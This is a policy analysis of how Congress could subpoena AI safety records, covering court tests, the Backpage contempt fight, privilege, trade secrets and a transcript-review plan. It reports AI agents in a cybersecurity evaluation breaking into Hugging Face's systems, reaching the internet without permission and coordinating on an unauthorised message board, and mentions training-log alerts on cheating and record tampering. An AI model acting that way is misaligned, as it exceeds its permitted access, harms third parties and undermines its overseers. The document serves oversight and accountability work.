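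*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned House subpoenas to Donald Trump's accountants and banks for his personal financial records. The Supreme Court set a stricter test for a president's papers, requiring judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how well Congress has documented its legislative purpose and how much the subpoena would burden the presidency. AI companies can't claim this protection, but a committee that can answer the same questions about its own subpoena will be in a strong position if the dispute goes to court.

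### Would a subpoena for AI safety records hold up?

A court asked to enforce a subpoena checks that the committee has a valid legislative purpose and authority over the subject, and that the documents are pertinent to the inquiry. The best modern example is the case of Backpage, a classified advertising website whose chief executive, Carl Ferrer, resisted a subpoena from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which was studying online sex trafficking. In August 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected his objections in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Carl Ferrer*.

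In deciding whether the subcommittee had a legislative purpose, Collyer relied partly on its letters to Backpage, which had listed areas of possible legislation. Ferrer's lawyers argued that the inquiry's goal was "more prosecutorial than legislative" and cited politicians' hostile remarks about the company. Following *Watkins*, Collyer answered that courts do not judge legislative purpose by testing members' motives.

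An AI subpoena should pass this test fairly easily because members are already working on laws that the records would inform, including Cantwell's incident-reporting plan and Hawley's liability legislation. A cover letter could explain that Congress cannot sensibly set a 48-hour reporting deadline without knowing how long OpenAI's staff took to understand the alerts they received. A letter that simply accused OpenAI of recklessness would give the company's lawyers more grounds to challenge the subpoena. Ongoing lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation would not defeat the subpoena. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court held that Congress could demand information for its own purposes even if the answers might also be useful in pending litigation.

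A committee's jurisdiction depends on what the House or Senate has assigned to it. House Oversight has the easiest case because House rules let it investigate "any matter" at "any time", an authority it cited in a May 2026 letter to OpenAI about conflicts of interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). House Energy and Commerce could rely on its responsibility for interstate commerce and consumer protection, and House Science on its responsibility for federal research and technical standards.

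Pertinence is harder to show because members and judges may not know what a training log is for, so the committee should explain in a sentence why it needs each kind of record. Scoring rules, for example, can show whether a developer's own tests rewarded a model for cheating, which bears on whether the law should require outsiders to review those tests. A demand for a copy of the model would be harder to defend, because the committee could answer most questions about a past incident from transcripts and logs, and a stolen copy of a powerful model could do a lot of damage.

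### Drafting the document schedule

A subpoena's schedule lists the documents the recipient must produce. The example below is a schedule for a subpoena to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. In it, "the Evaluation" means the cybersecurity evaluation during which OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, and "the Period" means May 12 to July 21, 2026.

1. Every version of the task prompts, system instructions, scoring rules and network settings for the Evaluation, with the dates when each version was in use.
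2. Complete transcripts, in their original electronic format, of every run during the Period in which a model used the unauthorised message board, reached the internet without permission or contacted Hugging Face's systems. Each transcript should include the model's outputs, tool calls, tool results and written reasoning.
3. All security and monitoring alerts about the Evaluation during the Period, including those of June 27 and July 5, with records of who received each alert, when, and what they did.
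4. Documents sufficient to show how OpenAI classified each model in the Evaluation under its Preparedness Framework, the date of the decision, who approved it, and which safeguards were in place when the Evaluation began.
5. For the main internal model involved, the training-log entries that show reward settings, changes to those settings, and alerts about cheating, unauthorised network access or tampering with records.
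6. Documents or figures sufficient to show how many times, in each month from September 2025 to August 2026, any OpenAI model reached the internet without permission during testing or internal use. For each kind of test or use that OpenAI has not checked, a statement of the reason.

A vaguer subpoena would replace all six items with "all documents and communications referring or relating to the safety of your models". That would cover the email of almost everyone at the company, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably object to the burden and, in the negotiation that followed, propose which documents mattered. Item 2 gives them much less room because a run either meets one of its three conditions or doesn't, and committee staff can compare the number of transcripts with published figures, such as the roughly 1,200 agents that METR and Redwood Research found on the message board.

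Committees do write vague requests. In its May letter, the House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for all documents and communications since the company's founding in 2015 "referring or relating to" an audit committee.

A broad request can produce many pages but few on the subjects that matter most, as happened with Backpage. The Senate subcommittee's narrower subpoena still included one very broad request, for documents on trafficking, prostitution and investigations of either. In November 2015 Backpage produced more than 16,800 pages. About 16,300 of them came from its responses to law enforcement subpoenas and were full of repetitive advertisements. It was preparing millions more when the subcommittee asked it to stop. For the three most important requests, about how Backpage screened advertisements and users, the company had produced 65 pages, 21 of them already public.

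In its instructions, the subcommittee told Ferrer to redact information that identified Backpage's users and to list, by the deadline, any documents he was withholding and why. It also let the company answer three requests with figures instead of the underlying documents, as item 6 does above. That option is useful because a subpoena for documents covers records a company already has, and OpenAI may never have compiled a monthly count.

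### What happens if the company refuses

Garvey (2017) explains in *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* that Congress can use contempt to coerce compliance or to punish someone for refusing. A committee that wants records needs to coerce compliance, but criminal contempt, the best-known procedure, mainly punishes refusal.

The contempt process starts when a witness misses the deadline or refuses to comply. The committee considers any objections, votes to recommend contempt and sends a report to its full chamber. If the House or Senate agrees, its presiding officer refers the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia. Section 194 of title 2 of the US Code gives that prosecutor a "duty" to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department says it can decline. Under section 192, a person who wilfully defies a subpoena commits a misdemeanour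 punishable by one month to one year in jail. General federal sentencing law allows fines of up to $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for an organisation. A fine of that size would have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, so the main deterrent is the possibility of jail for an executive.

Criminal contempt therefore depends heavily on the administration in power. In 2022 a jury convicted Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, of defying a subpoena from the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol. He served four months in prison. In April 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the appeals ruling that had upheld his conviction, after the Trump administration urged it to (Fortune 2026). In August the trial judge, Carl Nichols, refused to dismiss the case because prosecutors had not properly explained why they wanted to drop it (AP's *Judge for now refuses to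 dismiss Steve Bannon's conviction* (2026)). Prosecutors tried again on November 5. Bannon's lawyers did not object, which left nobody in court to defend the conviction, as legal experts complained (KBIA's *Both sides now?* (2026)).

The department's new explanation is partly that it does not want to prosecute a former presidential adviser who believed that executive privilege excused him from complying, which has little to do with AI companies. But the filing, quoted in Mallin's *DOJ again moves to dismiss Steve Bannon's contempt of Congress conviction*, also raises doubts about court precedent that prevented Bannon from arguing that his refusal was not wilful. If courts loosened that precedent, an AI executive who refused on a lawyer's advice might have a defence too.

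Other recent cases are at earlier stages:

- On September 16, 2026, the House held the financier Leon Black in contempt after he refused to give a deposition or hand over nondisclosure agreements in its investigation of Jeffrey Epstein. The Los Angeles Times' *House holds billionaire Leon Black in contempt of Congress over Epstein investigation* (2026) reports that members of both parties backed the resolution. Seven weeks later the Justice Department had brought no charges, according to NBC reporting cited in The White Rabbit Report's *The White Rabbit Digest (No. 10)* (2026), a newsletter. Black has also sued to block the subpoenas, and *Eastland* will be a serious obstacle for him.
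- On September 1 the House voted to hold two associates of former Representative Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick in contempt for failing to cooperate with an investigation (Roll Call's *House finds Cherfilus-McCormick associates in contempt* (2026)).
- A Senate committee took up contempt proceedings against Dr Anthony Fauci in August. Its next step was undecided when Viviani (2026) wrote *How contempt of Congress works*.

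These cases give a Democratic committee little reason to expect quick help from the Justice Department in 2027. A referral could still worry an AI executive, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges and a new administration takes office in January 2029. But a prosecution would not by itself get the committee any transcripts.

Under 28 U.S.C. 1365, the Senate can ask the federal district court in Washington to order a company to comply with a subpoena. A committee first sends the full Senate a resolution authorising the suit. If the Senate passes it, the Senate's own lawyers file the case, so the Justice Department cannot block it. The judge can enforce the subpoena but cannot narrow or cancel it. If the company defies the court's order, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose penalties until it produces the documents.

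The statute covers "any natural person" and bodies acting under state law, but does not list private companies. This may be why the Senate subcommittee addressed its second Backpage subpoena to Ferrer instead of the company. A Senate committee seeking OpenAI's records would be wise to name Sam Altman or the employee responsible for those records.

The House has no equivalent statute. It can pass a resolution authorising a committee to sue and then rely on the federal courts' general power to hear cases about federal law. Judges have allowed several such suits, mostly against executive officials, but the House has less precedent than the Senate for suing a company. An AI developer could spend months disputing whether the court should hear the case.

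Congress can also enforce a subpoena itself, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty. Its officers arrest the witness and can hold him until he complies. In the 1930s the Senate sentenced a Washington lawyer, William MacCracken, to ten days after people removed subpoenaed papers from his office and destroyed some of them. The Supreme Court upheld the Senate's power to punish him in 1935, and neither chamber has jailed anyone this way since. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* concludes that the power still exists, subject to practical limits. The House seems very unlikely to send its sergeant at arms to arrest an AI executive such as Sam Altman.

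### How long Backpage took

Companies seldom let a dispute reach court. Most cannot tolerate the bad publicity of a contempt proceeding, according to Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016). Backpage could tolerate it, and its case shows how long a determined company can resist a subpoena. The table draws on Collyer's opinion and the appeals court excerpts in Bean's *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2017 Appeals Court Opinion* (2020).

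| Date | Event | Days since first subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| July 7, 2015 | Subcommittee subpoenas Backpage for 41 categories of documents | 0 |
| October 1, 2015 | Subcommittee replaces this with a subpoena to Ferrer for eight categories | 86 |
| November 3, 2015 | Subcommittee overrules his objections | 119 |
| November 19, 2015 | Ferrer fails to appear at a hearing | 135 |
| March 17, 2016 | Senate votes 96–0 to authorise a lawsuit | 254 |
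| March 29, 2016 | Subcommittee applies to the court | 266 |
| August 5, 2016 | Court orders Ferrer to comply within ten days | 395 |
| September 13, 2016 | Supreme Court refuses a delay; Backpage produces about 110,000 pages | 434 |
| Late November 2016 | Backpage finishes producing documents it does not claim are privileged | About 505 |
| January 10, 2017 | Subcommittee holds its last hearing and publishes its report | 553 |

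Most of the delay came before the courts were involved. The subcommittee applied to the court about nine months into the 14-month wait for the large production. It had spent almost three months on an overbroad first subpoena and then given Backpage several chances to explain its objections. That patience helped in court, where Collyer contrasted it with Ferrer's refusal to negotiate, search properly or list what he was withholding. But starting with eight categories could have saved some of those nine months.

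Ferrer also tried to delay the production while he appealed. Collyer refused, writing that a delay would "reward Mr. Ferrer's dilatory conduct" (Bean 2020, *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2016 District Court Opinions*). She also ruled that he had lost the right to claim attorney-client privilege by waiting too long. But the appeals court put production of those documents on hold, and the subcommittee finished its investigation without them.

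The subcommittee used the documents in its final report, which found that Backpage had removed words suggesting that people in its advertisements were children and then published the edited versions. In 2018 Congress changed the law to make such websites easier to sue and prosecute.

The case is weaker as a legal precedent. In May 2017 the appeals court dismissed Ferrer's appeal because the subcommittee no longer wanted anything from him, and it vacated Collyer's rulings with the Senate's consent. Future judges may find her reasoning persuasive but need not follow it. The appeals court also held that it had no power to order the subcommittee to return or destroy Ferrer's documents, as he had asked. An AI company therefore needs to settle any terms for protecting its records before it hands them over.

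A House committee following the same timetable could barely finish within one Congress. If it subpoenaed OpenAI on February 1, 2027, it would receive a large batch of records around April 10, 2028, and most of the rest in June, about six months before the subpoena expired. A dispute over whether the House can sue could easily take up those six months. A Senate committee would have a firmer legal basis for suing and more time.

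OpenAI or Anthropic would probably also be harder to defeat in court than Backpage. Ferrer claimed that the First Amendment excused him from even searching for documents, and Just Security's *Judicial Enforcement of a Senate Subpoena of Backpage.com* called the subcommittee's argument seemingly "unassailable" on the facts as the court presented them. A sensible AI company would search its files, produce the uncontroversial documents, list those it withheld, and fight only over the most sensitive transcripts or training data. A judge would find it much harder to call that company uncooperative.

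### The House Judiciary demands of 2025 and 2026

The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, has sent the most formal demands to AI companies. The demands concerned speech, and press reports have sometimes confused the committee's letters with its subpoenas.

| Date | Recipients | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2025 | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X | Subpoenas | Foreign governments' rules on online speech |
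| March 6, 2025 | Alphabet | Subpoena | Alleged censorship with the Biden administration |
| March 13, 2025 | 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Letters | Alleged Biden administration pressure on AI companies to censor |
| April 17, 2025 | Reddit | Subpoena | Foreign speech rules |
| November 5, 2025 | OpenAI | Subpoena | Foreign speech rules |
| March 16, 2026 | Ten companies, including OpenAI | Letters about existing subpoenas | Duty to preserve and produce messages, including ones set to delete themselves |

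The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* page suggests that the committee's 16 demands of March 13 were not subpoenas, although Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* described them that way. The page labels the demands to Alphabet on February 26 and March 6 as subpoenas, but none of those sent on March 13. The page is incomplete, since it omits the subpoenas to Reddit and OpenAI, which appear in a footnote to the committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). Anthropic appears to have received only a letter.

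The OpenAI subpoena sought the company's communications with foreign governments about content moderation, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025). Jordan worried that rules in Europe, Britain and Brazil would affect what Americans could say on AI platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). The subpoena could have turned up material on how OpenAI handles harmful content, but it didn't target test transcripts or incident files.

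In response to the subpoenas on foreign speech rules, the companies had given the committee thousands of internal documents and communications with the European Commission by February 2026. The committee's report quotes Google employees writing in 2023 that the company did not "really have a choice" about joining supposedly voluntary European initiatives. It also reproduces TikTok material linking changes in the platform's global content rules to European law. The committee does not say how much of the material came from OpenAI.

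Some of the companies may have been glad to receive these subpoenas. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) says companies had to be compelled so that they could disclose documents "without interference by foreign governments". It adds that X had fought foreign takedown orders and Meta had asked the US government for support against foreign censorship. A subpoena gave such companies legal cover to share material that helped their cause. A demand for evidence of a company's own safety failures would be much less welcome, so the thousands of documents are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond to one.

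Jordan's committee did show how to keep a subpoena useful after a company first hands over records. In March 2026, after reports that European officials were moving to self-deleting encrypted messages, the House Judiciary Committee reminded the ten companies that the subpoenas were "continuing in nature" and covered such messages too (*Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*, 2026). A committee investigating AI could use the same wording to require transcripts of incidents that a company discovers after the original deadline.

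The committee can also move quickly. Its index lists letters to eight health insurers on December 15, 2025, and what appear to be subpoenas to the same eight insurers eight weeks later, on February 9, 2026. Casar wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic almost 17 weeks ago, without the backing of a committee chair.

### Do subpoenas serve partisan ends?

Companies have some reason to fear that committees use their investigative powers for partisan ends. Representative Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee spent much of 2025 and 2026 pursuing ActBlue, the main online fundraising platform for Democrats, and threatened its chief executive with contempt. The committee sent its first letter to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a liberal civil rights group, in April 2026 and was threatening contempt nine weeks later. In his March 2025 letters to technology companies, Jordan treated the Biden administration's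 concern with "harmful bias" in AI as possible censorship. A company that had worked on bias because one administration encouraged it then had to explain itself to the other party. Its employees might reasonably decide to put less in writing, which would leave future investigators with poorer records.

Democrats may be tempted to do something similar. In June 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sheldon Whitehouse asked large energy companies for pricing analyses, board materials, communications with Trump officials and details of undisclosed political contributions. The Morrison Foerster newsletter *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) treats the letter as a preview of how Democrats might investigate companies once in power. A similar request to an AI company would seek evidence about its politics as well as its models. The courts would probably not intervene, given how the Supreme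 Court treated lawmakers' motives in *Watkins*.

The committees' best reply is that nearly every subpoena recipient alleges a political motive. Black's lawyers called his contempt case politically motivated even though Republicans and Democrats on House Oversight had backed it unanimously. Ferrer said the government was singling Backpage out, even though 96 senators from both parties voted to take him to court. Because politicians run every congressional committee, Congress could hardly investigate anyone if a suspected political motive were enough to defeat a subpoena.

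A committee can do a lot to weaken the objection by asking the ranking member to sign the subpoena, even where the rules don't require it, and by leaving questions about lobbying and campaign donations out of a request for safety records. The AI break-ins are a good subject for such a subpoena because members of both parties have already sought answers about them.

The objection applies most strongly to what committees do with records after they get them. The Google email about having no real choice is good evidence that Google felt pressure. Whether that pressure amounted to censorship is a political judgement, and Jordan's staff chose which documents to quote in support of theirs. Committee staff could quote AI transcripts just as selectively, and a frightening passage from one run might be unrepresentative of the other 10,000. House rules partly remedy this by giving every committee member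 access to the committee's records, so the minority can check the majority's selection and publish a reply.

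## Objections a company will raise, and terms that can answer them

A company with good lawyers will seldom refuse a whole subpoena. It will hand over the records it is willing to share and object to releasing the rest, usually on the grounds that they are privileged, commercially secret, covered by a promise of confidentiality, personal or dangerous to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet had to argue any of this in public. Both withheld their logs in August, and no reason appears in Casar's follow-up letters or The Next Web's account of OpenAI's reply. Only legal privilege gives a company a serious argument that it has a right to withhold records from Congress. The other objections mostly concern who sees the records and on what terms.

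### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Both come mainly from common law, which judges make, and committees say it does not bind them. The Congressional Research Service's oversight manual (2026) explains that Congress's power to investigate comes from the Constitution, which also lets each chamber set its own procedures. The House Science Committee's rules let the chair decide whether to accept privilege claims, subject to an appeal to the committee. Bopp and Lay (2013), writing before *Mazars*, concluded that common-law privileges do not apply to Congress, though committees may choose to honour a legitimate claim.

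The companies' best answer comes from *Mazars*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) wrote that people who receive congressional subpoenas "have long been understood to retain common law and constitutional privileges", giving attorney-client communications as an example. Inside Political Law's *The Supreme Court's Mazars Decision Contains a Significant Suggestion* (2020) argues that this statement may have greatly weakened Congress's position. Just Security's *Supreme Court's Trump v. Mazars Ruling Gave Attorney-Client Privilege a Boost* calls the statement inaccurate but predicts that it will help companies anyway.

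The sentence was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind lower courts. The Congressional Research Service thinks the justices may only have been describing an informal custom. David Rapallo, a former staff director of the House Oversight Committee, suggests in *House Rules* (2022) that the sentence means a company can still claim privilege in other proceedings after Congress forces it to hand over privileged documents. That reading fits the Court's own example, in which a Senate committee subpoenaed a White House lawyer's notes about the Whitewater affair in 1995. President Clinton eventually turned them over, and in return the Senate conceded that he had not waived any privileges. But a company would reply that a privilege is normally a right to withhold a document, and a judge might agree.

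Neither side has been eager to have a court decide whether attorney-client privilege binds Congress. When John Eastman, a lawyer who had advised Donald Trump, sued to keep his emails from the January 6 committee, the committee avoided asking the judge to rule that privilege does not bind Congress, according to Inside Political Law's *January 6 Committee Filing Provides Further Support for Parties Asserting Attorney-Client Privilege* (2022). A committee that lost on this point would weaken the position of every later committee.

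For AI safety records, the dispute matters most when a company runs its incident review through lawyers. Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* recommends that lawyers hire and direct any outside forensic experts, because this strengthens a privilege claim. Working this way is reasonable, since staff may speak more frankly and a company in OpenAI's position can expect to be sued. But Congress may then have trouble getting the best explanation of a failure. If lawyers interviewed the OpenAI staff who saw an agent using the internet in late May, the company could publish its conclusions and still claim privilege over the interviews.

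The privilege has limits even in court. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that it protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Transcripts, alerts and network logs exist whether or not a lawyer asks for them, and sending copies to a lawyer does not make them privileged. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a consultant's report on its data breach. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. An AI developer similarly has to find out why its test environment failed before it can run the next test safely.

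This helps a committee because committees weigh whether a court would uphold the claim, according to the Congressional Research Service. They also consider how pertinent the documents are, whether the information is available elsewhere and how far the witness has cooperated. In *Attorney-Client Privilege in Congressional Investigations*, Ross advises lawyers to tell committee staff early which documents they expect to withhold. In a common compromise, the company lists those documents and produces the factual parts of its review but withholds the legal advice.

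Companies may also want a subpoena before they hand over anything privileged. Producing it voluntarily can waive the privilege in other lawsuits, and a company that was compelled to produce it has a better argument that the privilege survives. A written concession like the one Clinton obtained also helps, although a judge in someone else's lawsuit need not treat it as decisive.

The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination does not cover corporations, so a company cannot use it to withhold records. Individual engineers can still invoke it when a committee asks them to testify.

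### Trade secrets and the risk of publication

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A developer could plausibly claim that its training settings, scoring rules and private test questions are trade secrets. Publishing test questions could also ruin the test, because later models may train on them.

No general rule exempts trade secrets from a congressional subpoena. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos.' Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) says that trade secrets are often not immune from congressional investigators. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies keep trade secrets from the public, but not from Congress.

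Companies have more reason to worry about what happens after they hand over their records. Morrison Foerster tells clients to assume that anything they give Congress will become public, because committees control their own records and can quote them at hearings or print them in reports. The firm also expects state attorneys general, and possibly plaintiffs' lawyers, to use those reports as road maps.

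A company has little legal remedy if a member of Congress discloses its secrets during legislative work, because the Speech or Debate Clause rules out a lawsuit or prosecution over what members say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest in its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected him and his aides for that, but not for arranging private publication of the papers as a book. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973) the Court protected members and staff who had put schoolchildren's names and test papers in a committee report, but left open claims against officials who distributed the report to the public. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) it denied protection to a senator's press releases and newsletters. A member could therefore read out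 a company's training settings at a hearing without fear of a lawsuit, but would take a legal risk by putting them in a press release.

Congress's own rules give companies some protection. A House committee must vote before anyone can release evidence it took in closed session. Under Senate rules, a senator who leaks confidential committee business can be expelled and a staff member can be fired, though the Senate has never expelled anyone for it. But House rules open committee records to every House member, so a chair may not be able to keep a promise to limit access to a few people.

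In practice, Congress can answer this objection by asking for less, such as the scoring rules for one test but not the model's design or a list of its training data. Staff can inspect especially valuable material under supervision without taking copies.

### Promises to customers and evaluators

Developers sign confidentiality agreements with customers, testing contractors and outside evaluators. These agreements can't override a subpoena, and many allow disclosures that the law requires, often after notice to the other party. That exception doesn't cover voluntary requests, so a company may truthfully say that its contract prevents it from answering a member's letter in full.

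A subpoena solves this problem even when the company is willing to cooperate. The committee can give the company about a week to notify its contractors and customers, and let it replace the names of uninvolved customers with codes. It should not accept codes for victims of a break-in, because staff may need to call them to check the company's timeline. Congress also generally doesn't recognise agreements between a developer's lawyers and an evaluator's lawyers to share privileged material, according to Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations*, so the committee should not assume that such an agreement will prevent it from getting the records.

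### Personal data in transcripts

When a model breaks into a real system, its transcript may include the passwords, names and messages it found there, so disclosing a complete set of transcripts could expose the victims a second time. Casar (2026) asked OpenAI in September what had become of the credentials and data its models took. Records of everyday use may also contain customers' conversations. The Stored Communications Act restricts some online services from disclosing the contents of their users' messages and has no explicit exception for Congress. Courts have not settled whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot, but a company could reasonably cite it.

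Courts have handled personal details by separating them from everything else. Before *Mazars* reached the Supreme Court, the federal appeals court in New York told a trial judge to consider whether the banks needed to disclose sensitive details, such as medical services that Trump's employees had received, and ordered prompt delivery of the rest. The Supreme Court later set the ruling aside for other reasons, but the method is sensible. In transcripts, a company can replace each name with a consistent label, such as "Person 14", so that staff can still see when a model returned to the same person's account.

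### Dangerous detail

The companies' strongest objection, which no special legal privilege supports, is that disclosed records could help someone cause harm. A transcript of a successful break-in is close to a set of instructions, because it records what the model tried, what failed and which commands worked. If the software flaw is still unpatched, a reader could use it against other organisations that run the same software. Details from biology tests could be even more dangerous, because there is no equivalent of a software patch for a pathogen.

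A leak from a committee could therefore cause the kind of harm the committee is trying to prevent. It could happen without malice, as in 2009, when a confidential House ethics document became public after a junior employee stored it on a home computer with file-sharing software. Foreign intelligence services also have strong reasons to target a congressional office that holds 1,000 working attacks. The company could not inspect the committee's security beforehand or recover the files afterwards.

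Companies can also argue that Congress does not need this material to write laws. In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce a Senate committee's subpoena for President Nixon's White House tapes. It reasoned that legislation usually depends more on political judgement than on the "precise reconstruction of past events". It also found that the transcripts Nixon had released were an adequate substitute, and OpenAI could argue the same about its August report. Companies might add that Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own runs, and that other developers will be less willing to search if the results end up in the press.

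These are good reasons not to give a committee copies of working exploits, but weaker reasons to keep everyone in Congress from seeing the records. The Nixon case involved a president's confidential conversations and tapes that the House already had. In an AI inquiry, lawmakers may most need the exact sequence of events, because a rule for models that misunderstand their surroundings would differ from one for models that knowingly break in. Casar (2026) pointed out to Anthropic that while it withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented the incidents. OpenAI has let outside researchers examine its transcripts, so it evidently accepts that some outsiders can see them safely.

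### What each protection costs the committee

Committees and companies can combine several protections. Each makes the records safer but makes the committee's work harder.

| Term | How it works | Cost to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction with a log | The company removes passages and lists the place, length and reason for each | Staff depend on the company's description of what is missing |
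| In camera review | Staff read complete records under supervision and keep no copies | Staff cannot easily recheck a passage or quote it |
| Staged production | The company delivers records in batches by agreed dates | The company can send harmless material first and delay the rest |
| Cleared staff | Only people with security clearances see the most sensitive records | Few people qualify, and they may know little about AI |
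| Closed session | The committee hears evidence without the public or press | Using the evidence in public may require another vote |
| Expert intermediaries | Specialists examine the complete records and report to the committee | Members receive conclusions they may be unable to check |
| Written confidentiality terms | The committee agrees to rules on storage, access and notice before publication | The company gains time to prepare its response |

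The usefulness of in camera review depends heavily on its terms. In 1982 the Reagan administration ended a dispute over Interior Department records by letting a House committee see all of them for one day. Only members could take part, and they could take minimal notes but make no photocopies. Those terms may work for a short file that members can understand unaided. For thousands of pages of computer commands, a committee should insist on being able to bring its technical staff, search the files and return as often as necessary.

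Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security staff in separate classified sessions in April. Giving a briefing is a much smaller step than producing records, but it suggests that the companies would accept cleared staff as an audience. Most company records are not classified, so the clearance would mainly show that the government had vetted the reader.

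OpenAI's use of outside reviewers shows how expert intermediaries can fall short. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company, and METR took no payment from OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Hawley complained that they could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. Casar called them "hand-picked investigators" and noted that they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. These are fair objections to treating the review as a substitute for congressional access, though they seem harsh on the reviewers, who disclosed these limits themselves. Anthropic has since promised METR "wide-ranging access" for a review, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A committee would get more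 from such a review if it chose the experts, set their questions and received their full report.

Written terms, such as those Hawley offered technology companies in 2025, rely mainly on trust, because a company would struggle to enforce them in court and a new chair might not honour them. A House committee would also find it difficult to promise to return files, because it must pass its old records to the House clerk for archiving. It is safer for the committee never to take copies of the most dangerous passages.

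### A plan for 1,000 transcripts

Suppose a House committee wants 1,000 transcripts from a cybersecurity evaluation, and the company says 400 of them contain working exploit details. The committee could subpoena all 1,000, which would help the company with its contracts and any privilege claims. It could also agree in writing to accept the following plan as compliance.

1. By day 7, the company provides an index of all 1,000 transcripts, with the model, date, length and any security alerts for each. It also gives a digital fingerprint of every file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
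2. By day 21, it delivers the 600 transcripts without exploit details, with labels in place of personal data.
3. By day 60, it delivers redacted copies of the other 400 in four batches, in an order the committee chooses. It may remove exploit code, passwords, personal data and the addresses of vulnerable systems. It must leave in the model's reasoning and the sequence of its actions, except where they contain those details. Each gap carries a label, such as "31 lines: code that gained administrator access; flaw unpatched".
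4. From day 30, six reviewers can read and search the 400 originals in a secure room, on a computer with no network connection. The majority and minority each choose two cleared staff members and one outside expert. The company can check their notes for exploit details but can't remove anything else.
5. If the reviewers dispute a redaction, the chair and ranking member inspect the original and decide within five working days. If they disagree, the committee votes in closed session.
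6. Thirty days after a fix for a flaw becomes available, the company delivers the passages it removed because of that flaw, still without passwords or personal data.
7. The committee gives the company five working days' notice before publishing any extract. The company can object on security or privacy grounds, but the committee decides.

The reviewers could compare a random sample of the 400 redacted copies with the originals, rather than all of them. If the company had improperly redacted 20 copies, a sample of 60 would have less than a 4% chance of missing all 20. If the reviewers found even one, they could widen the check. A random sample could easily miss a single crucial passage, though, so they should also search all the originals for words such as "simulation", "monitor" and "hide".

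The committee would wait two months for the full set and might never hold a copy of some passages. The company would have to let six outsiders read its most sensitive transcripts and give up the final say over its redactions. Both should be able to accept these terms, particularly if the alternative is a court case that outlasts the Congress. The plan would have to change for transcripts with dangerous biological detail. Those passages would have to stay in the secure room because no software patch would make them safe to release, and at least one of the experts would need to be a biosecurity specialist.

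## Obtaining records from executive agencies

Federal agencies test some of the same AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic test themselves. A committee that cannot get an evaluation record from a company may therefore find a copy, or an independent test of the same model, at an agency. But the law favours Congress less when it seeks records from an agency, because the president can claim a constitutional right to withhold them and courts prefer to make the two branches negotiate. Companies seldom have a right to withhold records from a committee.

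### What the agencies hold

CAISI, the testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the obvious place to start. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so its results may show abilities that tests of the public version would miss. Experts from other agencies also take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and those agencies may have kept copies of the records.

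MeriTalk reported that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month and had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A committee should ask for these five agreements first. They would probably show what CAISI receives, how long it can keep the material and what it has promised to keep confidential. An agency would also have difficulty objecting that a request for five documents is burdensome.

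The public can see less of this work than it could a year ago. Commerce removed details of the three new agreements from its website in May without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI has about $15 million this year, roughly a sixth of its British counterpart's funding, and no law requires developers to give it anything, so its files may contain much less than the companies' do.

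Defence and intelligence agencies hold records too. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The Pentagon has its own tests of AI systems it buys. The Treasury is also setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which could hold records of those that AI models discovered.

### Does the June 2026 order bind companies?

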